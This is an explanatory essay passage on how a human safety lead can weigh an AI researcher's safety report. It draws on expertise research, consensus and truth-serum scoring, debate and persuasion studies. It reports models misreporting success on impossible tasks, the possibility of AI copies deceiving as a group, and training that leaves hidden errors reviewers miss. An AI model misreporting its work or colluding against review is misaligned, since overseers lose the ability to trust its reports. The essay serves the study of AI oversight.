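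So an AI researcher might do better than any human on a question that humans answer badly, but it could still fall well short of the 0.98 that the safety lead needs, because even the best forecaster in an irregular field is often wrong. Kahneman and Klein write that an algorithm also needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. The safety lead's laboratory has no agreed measure of a serious fault, and each new model differs from the ones before it.

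### When only experts can recognise experts

Some fields have real experts whom outsiders cannot identify. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can judge some of its results. Anyone can see whether a mechanic got the car to start. Few people can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so an outsider has reason to trust the profession and the licences it grants.

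In "subtle" fields, such as number theory, an outsider cannot tell good work from bad. A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so a novice has indirect evidence that particle physicists are competent. A subtle field with no such link is a "cognitive island", where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and art appreciation. He calls a field that is very hard, but not impossible, for outsiders to check a "cognitive swamp", and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

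On a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, a complete novice cannot find good advice, and someone with a little knowledge can get trapped. She judges advisers by her own views, so if those views are mistaken, she tends to pick advisers who share the mistake. They reinforce it, and she chooses her next adviser with even worse judgement. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In a field where mistakes are obvious, a crash or a car that won't start would interrupt the process.

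A laboratory could fall into this trap with its AI researchers. If its staff have a mistaken idea of what a safe model looks like, and keep the systems whose reports seem sound to them, the reports will tend to confirm that idea.

Experiments don't always settle which researchers are right. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, extremely faint ripples in space and time. Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected some, and other teams then built detectors and found none. The physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell whose detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985), and argued that experiments alone had not settled the dispute.

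Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that scientists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. AI developers can do something similar by deliberately giving a model a fault and seeing whether their tests find it. Both methods are reliable only to the extent that the artificial signal or fault resembles a real one.

### Why alignment may lack the feedback it needs

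Alignment research is linked to AI development, a field whose success is easier to see. Anyone can tell that AI developers know how to build capable models. But a capable model can still have a serious fault, so this success is weak evidence that anyone knows how to prevent such faults. So it is at least hard for outsiders to tell whether alignment research produces experts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that checking is also hard for insiders. They consider a plan in which AI agents help to research the safety of their successors, one generation after another. Each round has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming,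 but worry that honest work could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot say exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about the answer is systematically flawed.

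Bowkis and colleagues claim that a safety assessment depends on tasks of this last kind. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about how the powerful model would behave. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. So the assessment will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether humans or AI agents write it.

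Next they argue that such errors will be harder to find in the agents' work. Agents may make mistakes no human would make, produce more research than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments people cannot follow. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors reviewers miss. As evidence that models already misreport on hard tasks, they cite developers' tests with impossible coding problems, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These tests show that misreporting is real, but the developers could measure it because they knew the problems were impossible, and they would not know that about an open research question.

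Most sciences survive errors of judgement because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That belief did little harm in the meantime, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to do so reliably.

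The weakest point is the claim that the field lacks feedback. Researchers can test alignment methods on today's models, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misaligned behaviour in these models is often easy to catch. The dispute is therefore about whether lessons from weaker models will hold for much stronger ones. Feedback can also mislead researchers, as it misled the typhoid doctor, because penalising a model for visible signs of cheating can remove the signs without stopping the cheating.

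### What experiments and proofs can settle

A year earlier, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave a more hopeful account. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they only have to check whether a number went up, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the future, they can only think and argue, and they have to decide without seeing the answer first.

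He argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science because experiments and formal proofs keep correcting them. Much alignment research is normal science, and it has an advantage over biology because researchers can inspect and alter a model directly and repeat experiments at computer speed. So he thinks developers have a good chance of automating this part safely. He is less confident about conceptual alignment research, which people have a much weaker record of judging.

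The work of AI researchers that people can check may help them judge the work they can't. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of supervision. For example, one AI system could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, to test whether a person who doesn't know the subject ends up believing the true one. Researchers could also train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark.

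This answers a good part of Bowkis and colleagues' case, because it shows that much of the evidence in a safety assessment can be checked and that the uncheckable part may shrink as the methods improve. But Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues add that even experiments that look clear-cut involve judgement, for example about which bad behaviours to look for. Predicting performance on problems that nobody can mark also requires assuming that the pattern seen on problems people can mark will continue. Carlsmith accepts that this kind of evidence fails if the system deliberately behaves differently where people can check.

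So his argument helps the laboratory over the coming years more than it helps the safety lead now. She can believe more of the report than Bowkis and colleagues might suggest, but their objection still applies to the report's final step, the inference from the results to "no serious fault".

### Sorting the question

She can find out how much of the claim depends on that step by dividing it up:

1. Write down everything that has to be true for the conclusion to follow from the evidence.
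2. For each item, ask what would show that it was false, and whether anyone could see this before she has to decide.
3. If someone could, have that person check it, even if she can't follow the work herself.
4. If nobody could, ask whether people have made the same kind of judgement before in cases where they later learned the answer, and how closely those cases resemble this one.

In the invented laboratory, the result might look like this:

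| What has to be true | Can anyone check it in time? |
|---|---|
| The experiments gave the reported results | Yes, colleagues can rerun them |
| Any mathematical proofs are correct | Yes, a mathematician or a proof checker can go through them |
| The tests detect known kinds of fault | Largely, by planting such faults in existing models |
| The tests would detect faults peculiar to the next model | No, though predictions about earlier models give some evidence |
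| The evidence as a whole justifies "no serious fault" | No |

She should use the list to decide what to check, not to calculate a probability from its parts. When Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When he split the outcomes into detailed scenarios, the total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Even after the figures were adjusted to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were worse than their original ones.

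Even if her colleagues confirm everything they can, she has to ask how often a model with evidence this good still has a serious fault. To say "go", she needs that rate to be below about one in 51, and the laboratory has too few similar cases to estimate it. Rerunning more experiments would not give her an estimate, so she has to find out how good the AI researcher's judgement is on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

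## Comparing experts when no answer key exists

Psychologists, anthropologists and economists have devised ways to compare judges on questions whose correct answers nobody knows. These methods use only the judges' answers, so a novice can apply them without following anyone's reasoning. Each depends on an assumption about how a good judge's answers differ from a bad one's.

### Consistency

James Shanteau, the psychologist who compared good and bad fields for expertise, worked with David Weiss on a way to score a single judge. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must rate different cases differently and similar cases similarly. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides the first ability by failures of the second:

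CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's ratings differ between cases. Inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge rates the same case again. The ratio of the two is needed because a poor judge can do well on either measure alone. A judge who rates everything 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent, and one who rates at random gives different cases different ratings.

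Suppose two reviewers each rate the risk of three training methods twice, without remembering their first ratings. Discrimination is the variance of a reviewer's average ratings for the three methods, multiplied by two because the reviewer rated each method twice. Inconsistency is the variance within each pair of ratings, averaged over the three methods.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
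|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Reviewer 2 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 5, 9 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which the index separated experts from non-experts. In later simulations of air traffic control, controllers with higher scores made fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart. But controllers work in a field with good feedback, so their consistency probably came from skill. A reviewer who rated each method by the length of its description would be perfectly consistent, so her index would be infinite.

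The index is easy to measure for an AI system, because people can put the same case to fresh copies that have no memory of it. But AI systems can be very consistent about wrong answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five language models each question 25 times at each of two levels of randomness. Raising the randomness changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Yet on a small set of expert-level questions with two possible answers, accuracy was 5.7%, while random guessing would average 50%.

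A low score is therefore a good reason to reject an adviser, but a high one is weak evidence of skill.

### Agreement as a substitute for the answers

Anthropologists often know neither the right answers to their questions nor which of their informants are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both at once. Their method, cultural consensus analysis, assumes that each informant either knows an answer or guesses. People who know the answer agree with each other, while guessers agree only by luck. For true-or-false questions, the method works like this:

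1. Find the share of questions, m, on which each pair of informants agrees.
2. Remove the agreement due to luck by calculating 2m − 1. This equals the product of the two informants' competences, where competence is the probability of knowing an answer.
3. Use the products from three or more informants to solve for each one's competence.
4. Estimate the correct answers, giving more weight to the more competent informants.

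Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 86% of questions, Ann and Cal on 72.5%, and Ben and Cal on 70%. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ann's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Cal. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers people gave. In familiar subjects, Romney and colleagues got good results from as few as four informants.

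The method requires that each question have one right answer and that informants answer independently. It suits anthropologists better than safety leads because an anthropologist wants to know what a community believes. If every villager says a plant cures fever, she has correctly learned the local belief even if the plant does nothing.

Shared training can also make poor advisers look excellent. Suppose three advisers, Ann, Ben and Cal, each know half the answers and guess the rest. If they answered independently, each pair would agree on 62.5% of questions. But if Ben and Cal learned from the same teacher and agree on 92.5%, the formula gives each of them a competence of 0.92 and Ann only 0.27.

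AI systems often resemble Ben and Cal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

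Agreement between different models can still work well in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had a strong model write 12 candidate answers to each problem and used the consensus of other models to choose between them. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, this method did as well as a perfect selector could have. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' figures suggest that this is because models' wrong answers to AIME problems are more scattered, which makes them easier to outvote. When a model's most common answer to an AIME problem was wrong, that answer made up only 20–63% of its wrong answers, compared with 65–87% on another set of mathematics problems.

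In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied a method close to cultural consensus analysis to language models. They estimated each model's accuracy from how often its answers matched the others', then gave more weight to models with higher estimates. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI systems, four strong models scored 90.4% with this weighting and 89.3% with a simple majority vote. The best single model scored 91.0%, though nobody could have picked it out without the answers. On the 13,886 questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, weighting raised the score from 17.2% to 24.8%, about what blind guessing gets with four options. Selecting for shared mistakes made these questions unusually hard, but a safety lead would have no way to know whether her own question was of this kind.

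### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority that knows better may be able to foresee the majority's mistake. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this to correct a vote in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to say yes too. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. So the predictions overstate the yes vote. If 65% say yes and the average prediction is 75%, then "no" gets 35% instead of the predicted 25%, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer as well as the correct one.

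MIT News reported tests of the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

The surprisingly popular method has done worse with language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared it with four other ways of combining answers, including majority voting and confidence weighting, and none was consistently better than asking one model once. On the expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The method needs some voters who know the right answer and expect the majority to get it wrong, and groups of models rarely contain them. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at finding the right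 answer.

Ai and colleagues found another problem when they simulated four advisers whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%. On questions with two options, a majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time. When most voters are right, there is no popular mistake to correct, and the method can overturn a correct majority.

### Scores that reward honesty

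All the methods so far assume that judges say what they think, but an adviser with something to gain may not. Economists have therefore looked for payment schemes that make honesty the best strategy even when nobody can check the answers.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed one such payment, which uses the same two questions as the Philadelphia example. A respondent who gives answer k earns:

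score = log(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, y_k is the group's average prediction for answer k (a geometric mean), and p_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If everybody in the Philadelphia example predicts 75% yes, each person who says no scores log(0.35/0.25), or about 0.34, and each person who says yes scores about −0.14. The second part, weighted by α, penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

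Honesty gives the best expected score because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. Someone who loves a film takes her own reaction as a small piece of evidence that others loved it, so she expects the group to underestimate how many did. This makes her true opinion the answer she thinks most likely to be surprisingly common, even if she believes she is in the minority. The argument assumes that the group is large and that its members start from the same background beliefs and want high scores.

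Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts somebody else's. In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), the organiser uses each person's report to calculate the probability of each report a second person might give. The first person is paid more if the second person's actual report had a higher probability. Suppose that half of all training methods have a fault and that each of two inspectors judges correctly 80% of the time. An inspector who sees a fault should think there is a 0.68 chance that the other saw one too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the payment is the logarithm of the calculated probability, her expected payment is −0.63 if she reports the fault and −0.90 if she hides it, so honesty is her best choice as long as the other inspector is honest.

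But if both inspectors always say "no fault" without looking, each scores −0.39 every time, which is better than they would do by reporting honestly. Later versions fix this by subtracting the score that a prediction made without the inspector's report would get. A pair who always say "no fault" then score zero, because their reports add no information, while honest inspectors score about 0.07 each on average.

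The fix does not stop the members of a group from all lying in the same way. If every inspector reports a fault when she sees none and no fault when she sees one, their reports predict each other exactly as well as honest reports would. Prelec's score has the same weakness if everyone swaps their answers and adjusts their predictions to match.

### Tests on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the corrected version of peer prediction to score language models. A separate small model estimated how much one model's answer helped to predict another's. The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the small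 model had only 0.135 billion parameters and nobody gave the system correct answers to learn from. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

A weak predictor may be an advantage here. It cannot work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the first model's answer, and a misleading answer damages its prediction more than it would a strong predictor's. This is encouraging for people who supervise systems with more knowledge than they have.

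The method works better for comparing advisers over many questions than for checking one answer. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. On single questions, the correlation between score and correctness was at most 0.19, though they point out that such correlations tend to be low when one measure has only two values, right or wrong. When they compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

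Whether honest answers score higher than deceptive ones also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller predictor did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The mathematical guarantee covers only an adviser who deceives alone.

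Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score to train a model not to change its answers to please the user. For each question, they sampled several answers from the model and treated them as the respondents. Under pressure, the trained model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. They point out that the score draws out the model's own belief, whether or not it is correct.

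Scoring finished answers has worked less well than training. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 pieces of code review. Every version of Prelec's score was about one point less accurate than a majority vote, although the scores estimated how likely each answer was to be right with 21 to 32% less error. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to the models' shared training and to their not being strategic, because they had no incentive to score high.

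A related method drops the payment and looks for the set of answers in which each is easiest to predict from the rest. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, trained this way without human labels, performed about as well as one trained with them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes such results to how much a model has already learned from its original training data. The method should therefore help with questions that resemble that data, but it offers less reassurance about a fault that nobody has seen before.

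### When the adviser does not care about the score

A human consultant will usually work for a high score if the organiser pays for it, but an AI system may have no use for money. Training partly solves this problem, because developers adjust the system until its answers score well, whether or not it wants anything. However, they can train it only on the questions they ask, so it might learn to be honest in general or only on the kinds of questions they score.

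In the example of the two inspectors, hiding a fault lowers an inspector's average payment by 0.27, from −0.63 to −0.90. If she would gain more than that when the model goes ahead, she will lie about that one fault, and she can still be honest in thousands of other reports. The organiser can raise her payment until honesty is worth more to her than the lie. No increase will work with an adviser that wants a release and does not want the payment.

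Asking more copies of the same AI researcher makes this worse, because the copies may all have the same aim and could then deceive as a group. The safety lead would do better to ask systems from other developers, which may share the researcher's misconceptions but are less likely to share its aims. She could also mix in questions whose answers the laboratory already knows, to check whether the systems agree because they are right.

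The consistency check is the easiest of these methods for her to use now, since it needs only one adviser. She can give several fresh copies of the AI researcher the same evidence in different words, mixed with evidence about methods that are known to leave faults. If the verdict on the new method changes with the wording, she can say "wait" without looking further. If the verdict stays the same, her probability of 0.6 should hardly move, because a system with a fixed misconception or aim could be just as consistent as one that is right.

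## Weighing the arguments an AI researcher gives

The AI researcher has given the safety lead an argument as well as answers, and she will be tempted to judge the claim by how good the argument sounds. A novice can learn something from an argument she cannot follow, but the methods for doing so were developed for human speakers.

### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In one, direct argumentative justification, the listener comes to have good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. Novices seldom gain this kind of justification, because most of the premises are esoteric and a rival expert will usually dispute how well they support the conclusion.

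In indirect argumentative justification, the listener judges the speaker rather than the argument. Suppose two experts debate, and the second rebuts every piece of evidence the first offers, but the first never rebuts what the second says. A novice can't tell whether any of the rebuttals are correct, but she can see that the first expert keeps failing to reply. Goldman calls the second expert's advantage dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign that she knows more about the subject or uses her knowledge better. The novice infers that greater expertise best explains what she saw, and that the better expert is more likely to be right.

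Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can manage them without knowing more. He cites Scott Brewer's (1998) warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. There was one in the time of the sophists, and Brewer sees another in legal systems where opposing sides compete to persuade the court.

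Outarguing an opponent is a weaker sign of expertise in an AI researcher than in a human. A person who can answer every objection has usually spent years learning the answers. A language model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not a good reply exists. If the safety lead has a second AI system attack the report, both systems will probably keep producing replies for as long as she lets them.

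She can learn more if her colleagues write some objections they know to be sound and some they know to be mistaken, and put both kinds to the AI researcher without saying which is which. If it concedes the sound ones and rebuts the mistaken ones, it shows some grasp of the subject. Rebutting or conceding every objection would show only a habit. This works only for objections her colleagues can judge, so she learns less about the final step of the argument.

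The safety lead might instead ask for an argument simple enough for her to follow. Nguyen sees a danger in this request. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, he starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that people who must explain themselves in public invent reasons for public consumption. He adds that the demand can also change what experts do. Many of their real reasons make sense only to other experts, so under pressure they may stick to actions they can justify to outsiders. An AI researcher that has to satisfy the safety lead might likewise choose tests that are easy to explain over tests that are more likely to find a fault. It would be better for the AI to write the full argument for her most expert colleagues and a summary for her, and for the colleagues to compare the two.

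### Is checking easier than producing?

This assumes that the colleagues can check the argument even though they could not have produced it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can usually do this. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Wentworth thinks that people who delegate intellectual work they could not do themselves mostly end up like this client, not knowing what to ask for and unable to tell when they have failed to get it.

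Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this "proves way too much", since most office work consists of successfully delegated tasks. He thinks delegation works because it is very often easier to become confident that work is correct than to do it. Wentworth answered that most successful delegation fits one of three descriptions: the client could have done the work herself, she only needs to keep up appearances, or she is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. Medicine works to some extent for the last reason. Placebos fool patients easily, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

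Paulson then pointed out that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, could not design an iPhone. Wentworth agreed, but guessed that Steve Jobs could have done nearly any single piece of the work, and that this largely explains why Apple has had no comparable success since. A guess about one company is weak evidence against Paulson's much broader observation.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, made a more useful distinction between achievements that are hard to engineer but easy to recognise and those that are also hard to recognise. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without understanding rockets, because anyone could see whether they had landed. Louis XV of France had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but his contemporaries had no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked. Wentworth largely accepted this. His only objection was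 that alignment would not then be as hopeless for people as for machines, because people can learn to recognise a solution as they come to understand the problem better.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, to a view that, he reports, Christiano has summarised as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth expects that if he closely researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find a defect that makes his life worse and that he had never noticed. For example, a badly placed chair and screen can give someone a sore neck hours later, and she may not connect the two.

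Several commenters objected that Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking work is easy, when their claim was only that checking it is easier than producing it. A buyer can find out whether a chair is comfortable far more easily than she can build one, even if she misses some of its defects. Wentworth answers that, where AI could be catastrophic, a single property that is both necessary for safety and hard to check is enough to make the plan of delegating the work fail.

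The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether checking is easier than producing matters to someone deciding whether to delegate a task or do it herself. The safety lead already has the finished report and must decide whether to act on it. If her colleagues' review misses too many errors, it doesn't help her that doing the research would have been harder for them than reviewing it.

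Wentworth once argued to Christiano that, of all the possible ten-page alignment proposals a reviewer would approve, only a tiny fraction are correct, because being correct is a demanding extra condition. Christiano objected that the same reasoning would condemn nearly all convincing proposals written by people, a conclusion he considered only partly true. He thought that counting proposals missed the considerations that matter. Wentworth replied that a human author can at least observe how she arrived at her own proposal. They agreed that their dispute depended on whether better evaluation helps much before it is close to perfect. Christiano thinks it obviously does. His objection succeeds against an argument based only on counting, because the number of bad but convincing reports that could exist matters less than how the author comes to write one of them.

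AI systems can also help with the checking. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at two AI developers, gives the example of a very large program. People are poor at finding bugs in code, but if a second language model points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

Leike's example works because someone claims that a fault exists, and others can check that claim by looking where the fault is said to be. The AI researcher claims that no serious fault exists, which nobody can confirm by looking in one place. Its bad news is therefore easier to check than its good news. If it had reported a fault, colleagues could probably have reproduced it, and the safety lead could have said "wait" with some confidence. A helper that finds no error in the report gives her weaker evidence, because it may have missed one.

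Defenders of delegation also reply that a reviewer can send back anything she finds too obscure, just as a software manager can reject code that nobody can read. The safety lead should certainly do this, but it will not remove mistaken arguments that look easy to check.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields having the same trouble evaluating research. Developers who want AI to automate profitable research will have to work on this problem, including those who only want more capable models. But he notes that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that the solutions may come too late for alignment research.

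### What happens when AI systems argue

If bad arguments can sound as convincing as good ones, it matters how convincing an AI system can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with experienced persuaders. AI had already changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did in text conversations. The next study recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

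A fourth experiment measured real donations to charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 points over a control condition, while the confidence interval for the AI's effect was 16.6 to 26.0 points. The AI also got higher ratings on all seven mechanisms that might explain persuasion.

Opinions and donations have no correct answer, so these two experiments can't show whether AI is equally good at persuading people of falsehoods. They do give the safety lead a reason to discount her feeling of being convinced, because a very persuasive adviser would probably have convinced her whether or not its claim was true.

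A persuasive adviser may be easier to judge when an opponent argues against it. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that they had read and the judges had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after watching a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. Persuasiveness seems to have helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than its opponent, at least when each could expose the other's mistakes.

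The same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their judges, all language models, did better after a debate than after listening to a single adviser who might have been assigned the wrong answer. But debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

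These experiments resemble the laboratory, where the AI researcher knows things the safety lead doesn't. But a debater in the experiments could quote a passage that settled the question, and no passage can settle whether the next model will have a fault. Two years later, Bowkis and colleagues raised two broader doubts about debate. First, debate splits a hard question into smaller ones, but human experts will still disagree about some of these, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model tells us about a stronger one. Second, debate suits a chain of deductions, where the judge can examine the one disputed step. A safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a mistake, and nobody has a satisfactory method for debating how strong the evidence is as a whole.

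An AI's argument can mislead a reader even in mathematics, where an argument either works or doesn't. In 2025 Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5, then a leading model, five new conjectures about choosing the best combination of items. It produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier ones and failed on the other two. Bowkis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can write convincing but false proofs. A mathematician or a proof checker can catch such proofs, but there is no equivalent check on the step from the evidence to a conclusion of "no serious fault".

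Many AI systems also display something that looks like their reasoning, often in shortened form, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can lead people to defer for the wrong reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem able to reason, but the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues ran no experiment and don't claim that seeing the steps necessarily makes people defer. They argue that people defer when they also believe that the system knows better than they do.

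The studies they cite, mostly from medicine, give this some support. In one, people working with AI advice often failed to notice that two explanations stressed opposite features of a case. Some who read an explanation that contradicted known medical facts decided "the model must know something I don't". Elsewhere, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

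The last result suggests that the safety lead's most expert colleagues should read the AI researcher's explanations, since they have a better chance of finding a mistake. The safety lead is a layperson on this question, and an explanation may make her more confident without making her more accurate. Lack and colleagues go further and want to discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons at all. That makes some sense for patients, but in a research laboratory it would deprive the best reviewers of explanations in which they might find an error.

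### What training for approval does to errors

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers and adjusting the systems to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. This can teach a system to avoid mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it can only discourage the ones reviewers notice. The errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and this can happen without any intention to deceive. Training on approval can therefore favour answers that seem right, much as Brewer's market for demeanour favours experts who seem credible.

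*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train models on human judgments, affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. Judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. The training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The judges might have done better with more time, but reviewers who face a large volume of AI research will be short of time too.

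The invented laboratory shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI researcher writes 100 reports like the one on the safety lead's desk, 60 of them sound and 40 flawed. Reviewers pass 95% of the sound reports, 20% of those with visible flaws, and 80% of those with hidden flaws. Before training for approval, 4 of the 40 flawed reports have hidden flaws, and afterward 36 do.

| | 4 hidden flaws | 36 hidden flaws |
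|---|---|---|
| Sound reports passed | 57 | 57 |
| Reports with visible flaws passed | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Reports with hidden flaws passed | 3.2 | 28.8 |
| All reports passed | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| Share of passed reports that are sound | 85% | 66% |

In the second column, the AI researcher is no better at research and the reviewers are just as careful, yet they pass 87 reports instead of 67. The laboratory could easily mistake this for progress, even though the reviewers' approval has lost most of its value.

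The likelihood ratio shows that loss most clearly. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Before training, a sound report had a 95% chance of passing and a flawed one a 26% chance, so a pass was about 3.7 times as likely for a sound report. After training, a flawed report had a 74% chance of passing, and the ratio fell to 1.3. If the safety lead treats a sound report as one whose claim is true, a pass would raise her probability that the claim is true from 0.6 to 0.85 before training, but only to 0.66 after it.

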